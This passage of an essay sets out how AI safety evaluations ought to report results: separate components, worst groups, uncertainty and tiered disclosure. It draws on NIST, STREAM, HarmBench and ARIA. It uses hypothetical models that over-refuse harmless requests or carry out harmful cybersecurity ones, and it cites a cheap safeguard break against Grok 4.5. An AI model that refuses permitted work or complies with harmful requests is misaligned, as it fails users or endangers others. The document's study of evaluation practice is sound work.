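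Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union give similar advice to outside evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends identifying sub-components and measuring them separately, or at least without confusing one with another. However, it does not cover refusal testing or the interpretation of results, the two subjects on which an evaluator of models A, B and C would most need advice.

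Neither instruction would stop A's developer from measuring both refusal rates and then publishing only the score of 75. NIST's draft AI 800-2, introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, comes closer. It is voluntary and has a section on analyzing and reporting results. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, and carefully qualified claims.

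The draft also advises evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes it. This wording makes item-level reporting optional, but it is very useful because outsiders can use the results to count flips and, if the items have labels, to calculate results by group.

The Princeton researchers want the final version to go further. They tested 14 models, running each task five times, and they point out that a 70% success rate can describe two different agents. One always fails the same tasks, so its operator can avoid giving it those tasks, while the other fails different tasks each time, which its operator can't predict. They ask evaluators to report how much each task's result varies between runs, the worst outcomes and the severity of failures. Their overall reliability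 score combines consistency, robustness and predictability, but keeps safety separate.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It asks developers to report the number of test items, representative statistics such as the mean or maximum, a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. It also asks them to state which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether they registered those criteria in advance. Reed (2025) used the standard to compare reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

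STREAM's summary checklist has no item for results by component or group. A developer could therefore satisfy it by reporting one average across questions about several stages of making a weapon, even if the model did very well on one stage and badly on the rest.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu et al.) criticizes HarmBench for reporting a single attack success rate across very different kinds of harm. The paper's ten recommendations include defining each harm a benchmark targets, justifying any severity scale and accounting for uncertainty. None is to report a separate result for each harm, although the recommendation to define each one comes close. Severity also needs more attention, since only 36 of the 210 benchmarks the paper reviews distinguish levels of harm, and only 14 of those justify the levels.

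A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls for detailed breakdowns by features of the test questions that might affect performance, "instead of or alongside" aggregate figures.

The ARIA pilot shows how much readers can learn from such a breakdown. NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx*, a set of slides, describes the planned output as a tree of scores rather than a single number. The published examples cover one application for each task. Each application has a top risk score from 0 to 10, then scores for three kinds of testing, then scores for individual questions. The top score is always the worst of the three testing scores. The meal planner, for example, scored 6.30 with fixed prompts, 3.39 with people trying to break it and 2.80 with ordinary users, so its top score is 6.30 rather than the average of 4.16.

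The TV application's highest risk score, 4.29, came from testing with ordinary users. It is the average of 3.58 from annotators and 5.00 from users' own answers. Poor usefulness raised the users' score. On individual questions, the application scored 0.0, the lowest possible risk, for revealing spoilers, and 5.00 each for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying. Without these separate scores, the overall 5.00 could suggest that users saw spoilers.

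The figures also imply that the users' score is the median of five questions. Using the mean, 3.33, would have lowered the application's top score from 4.29 to 3.55. Readers can work this out only because NIST published the figures for every level.

In July 2026, NIST released draft templates for public documentation of AI systems. A table of components, limits and worst groups would fit in such a template.

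### Long tables, selective quotation and misuse

Evidence from medicine suggests that people will read detailed results if the table is short, despite the common objection that nobody reads them. *Using a drug facts box to communicate drug benefits and harms* (Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch, 2009) reports two randomized trials with members of the public. Some participants saw advertisements with the usual fine print. Others saw advertisements with a one-page table in place of the fine print, which listed benefits and side effects separately, with numbers.

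When choosing between two heartburn drugs, 68% of the people who saw the table picked the more effective one, compared with 31% of those who saw the fine print. In the second trial, 72% of those who saw the table correctly stated how much a statin reduced risk, compared with 9% of the others. The study did not compare the table with a single score, and its participants were not a release committee, so it is stronger evidence for short tables of separate results than against composite scores.

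Many readers will still stop at the summary. The misleading abstracts that Cordoba and colleagues found show what can go wrong there, even when the full results are in the paper. The summary should therefore state the worst result in numbers, as the one for models A, B and C does. After it, the report can follow a fixed order:

1. Limits that the system missed
2. The worst group on each component
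3. Refusals lost since the previous version
4. All components
5. The composite, if there is one

A fixed order also helps limit selective quotation. A's developer could truthfully advertise that its model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and B's developer could truthfully advertise that its model answers 95% of harmless ones. The more components a report has, the easier it is to find a flattering one, and some will look good only by chance.

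Printing only a composite doesn't remove this temptation, because a developer can choose the weights instead. Evaluators can address it better by naming the main components before testing and keeping them in the same order in every edition, so a missing row is easy to notice. They can also print opposing results in one easily copied sentence, such as "A refuses 95% of harmful requests and 45% of harmless ones." A developer can still quote only part of the sentence, but a journalist with the report can quickly find the rest.

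Misuse is a more serious concern. If a public table shows that B carries out 60% of harmful cybersecurity requests, an attacker learns which model to try and what to ask it for. ISED suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the system's developer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* uses a similar division for biological risks. Under its tiers, high-level findings and study limitations are public, but detailed analysis normally stays within trusted networks and specific vulnerabilities normally stay private.

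A safety report can apply the same idea with a public part and two restricted annexes:

| Reader | What the reader receives |
|---|---|
| Public | Every component's result, interval and limit, and the size of the worst group's result |
| Trusted reviewers | The names of sensitive groups, the full results by group and the test methods |
| Developer | The prompts and attacks that worked |

Under this scheme, B's public entry would show that the model carried out 60 of 100 requests in its worst group, without naming cybersecurity. Readers would still learn how large the failure is. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers who leave out sensitive details give them to an independent third party and publish a statement from that party. For B, the statement could confirm that the public figure matches the annex and that no other group did worse.

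Hiding the overall rates would protect much less. FAR.AI estimated that someone could break Grok 4.5's safeguards against cyberattacks for $24, which suggests that attackers can find some weaknesses cheaply without a report. Buyers and officials are less likely to run such tests themselves, so they lose more than attackers do when a developer withholds the result.

Another reason to keep test questions private is that developers may train later models on public ones, deliberately or not, and the test then stops measuring how a model handles new requests. An evaluator can still publish each outcome under a permanent item number, with a broad severity label. Outsiders could then count the items whose outcomes changed between model versions and check the totals without seeing the prompts.
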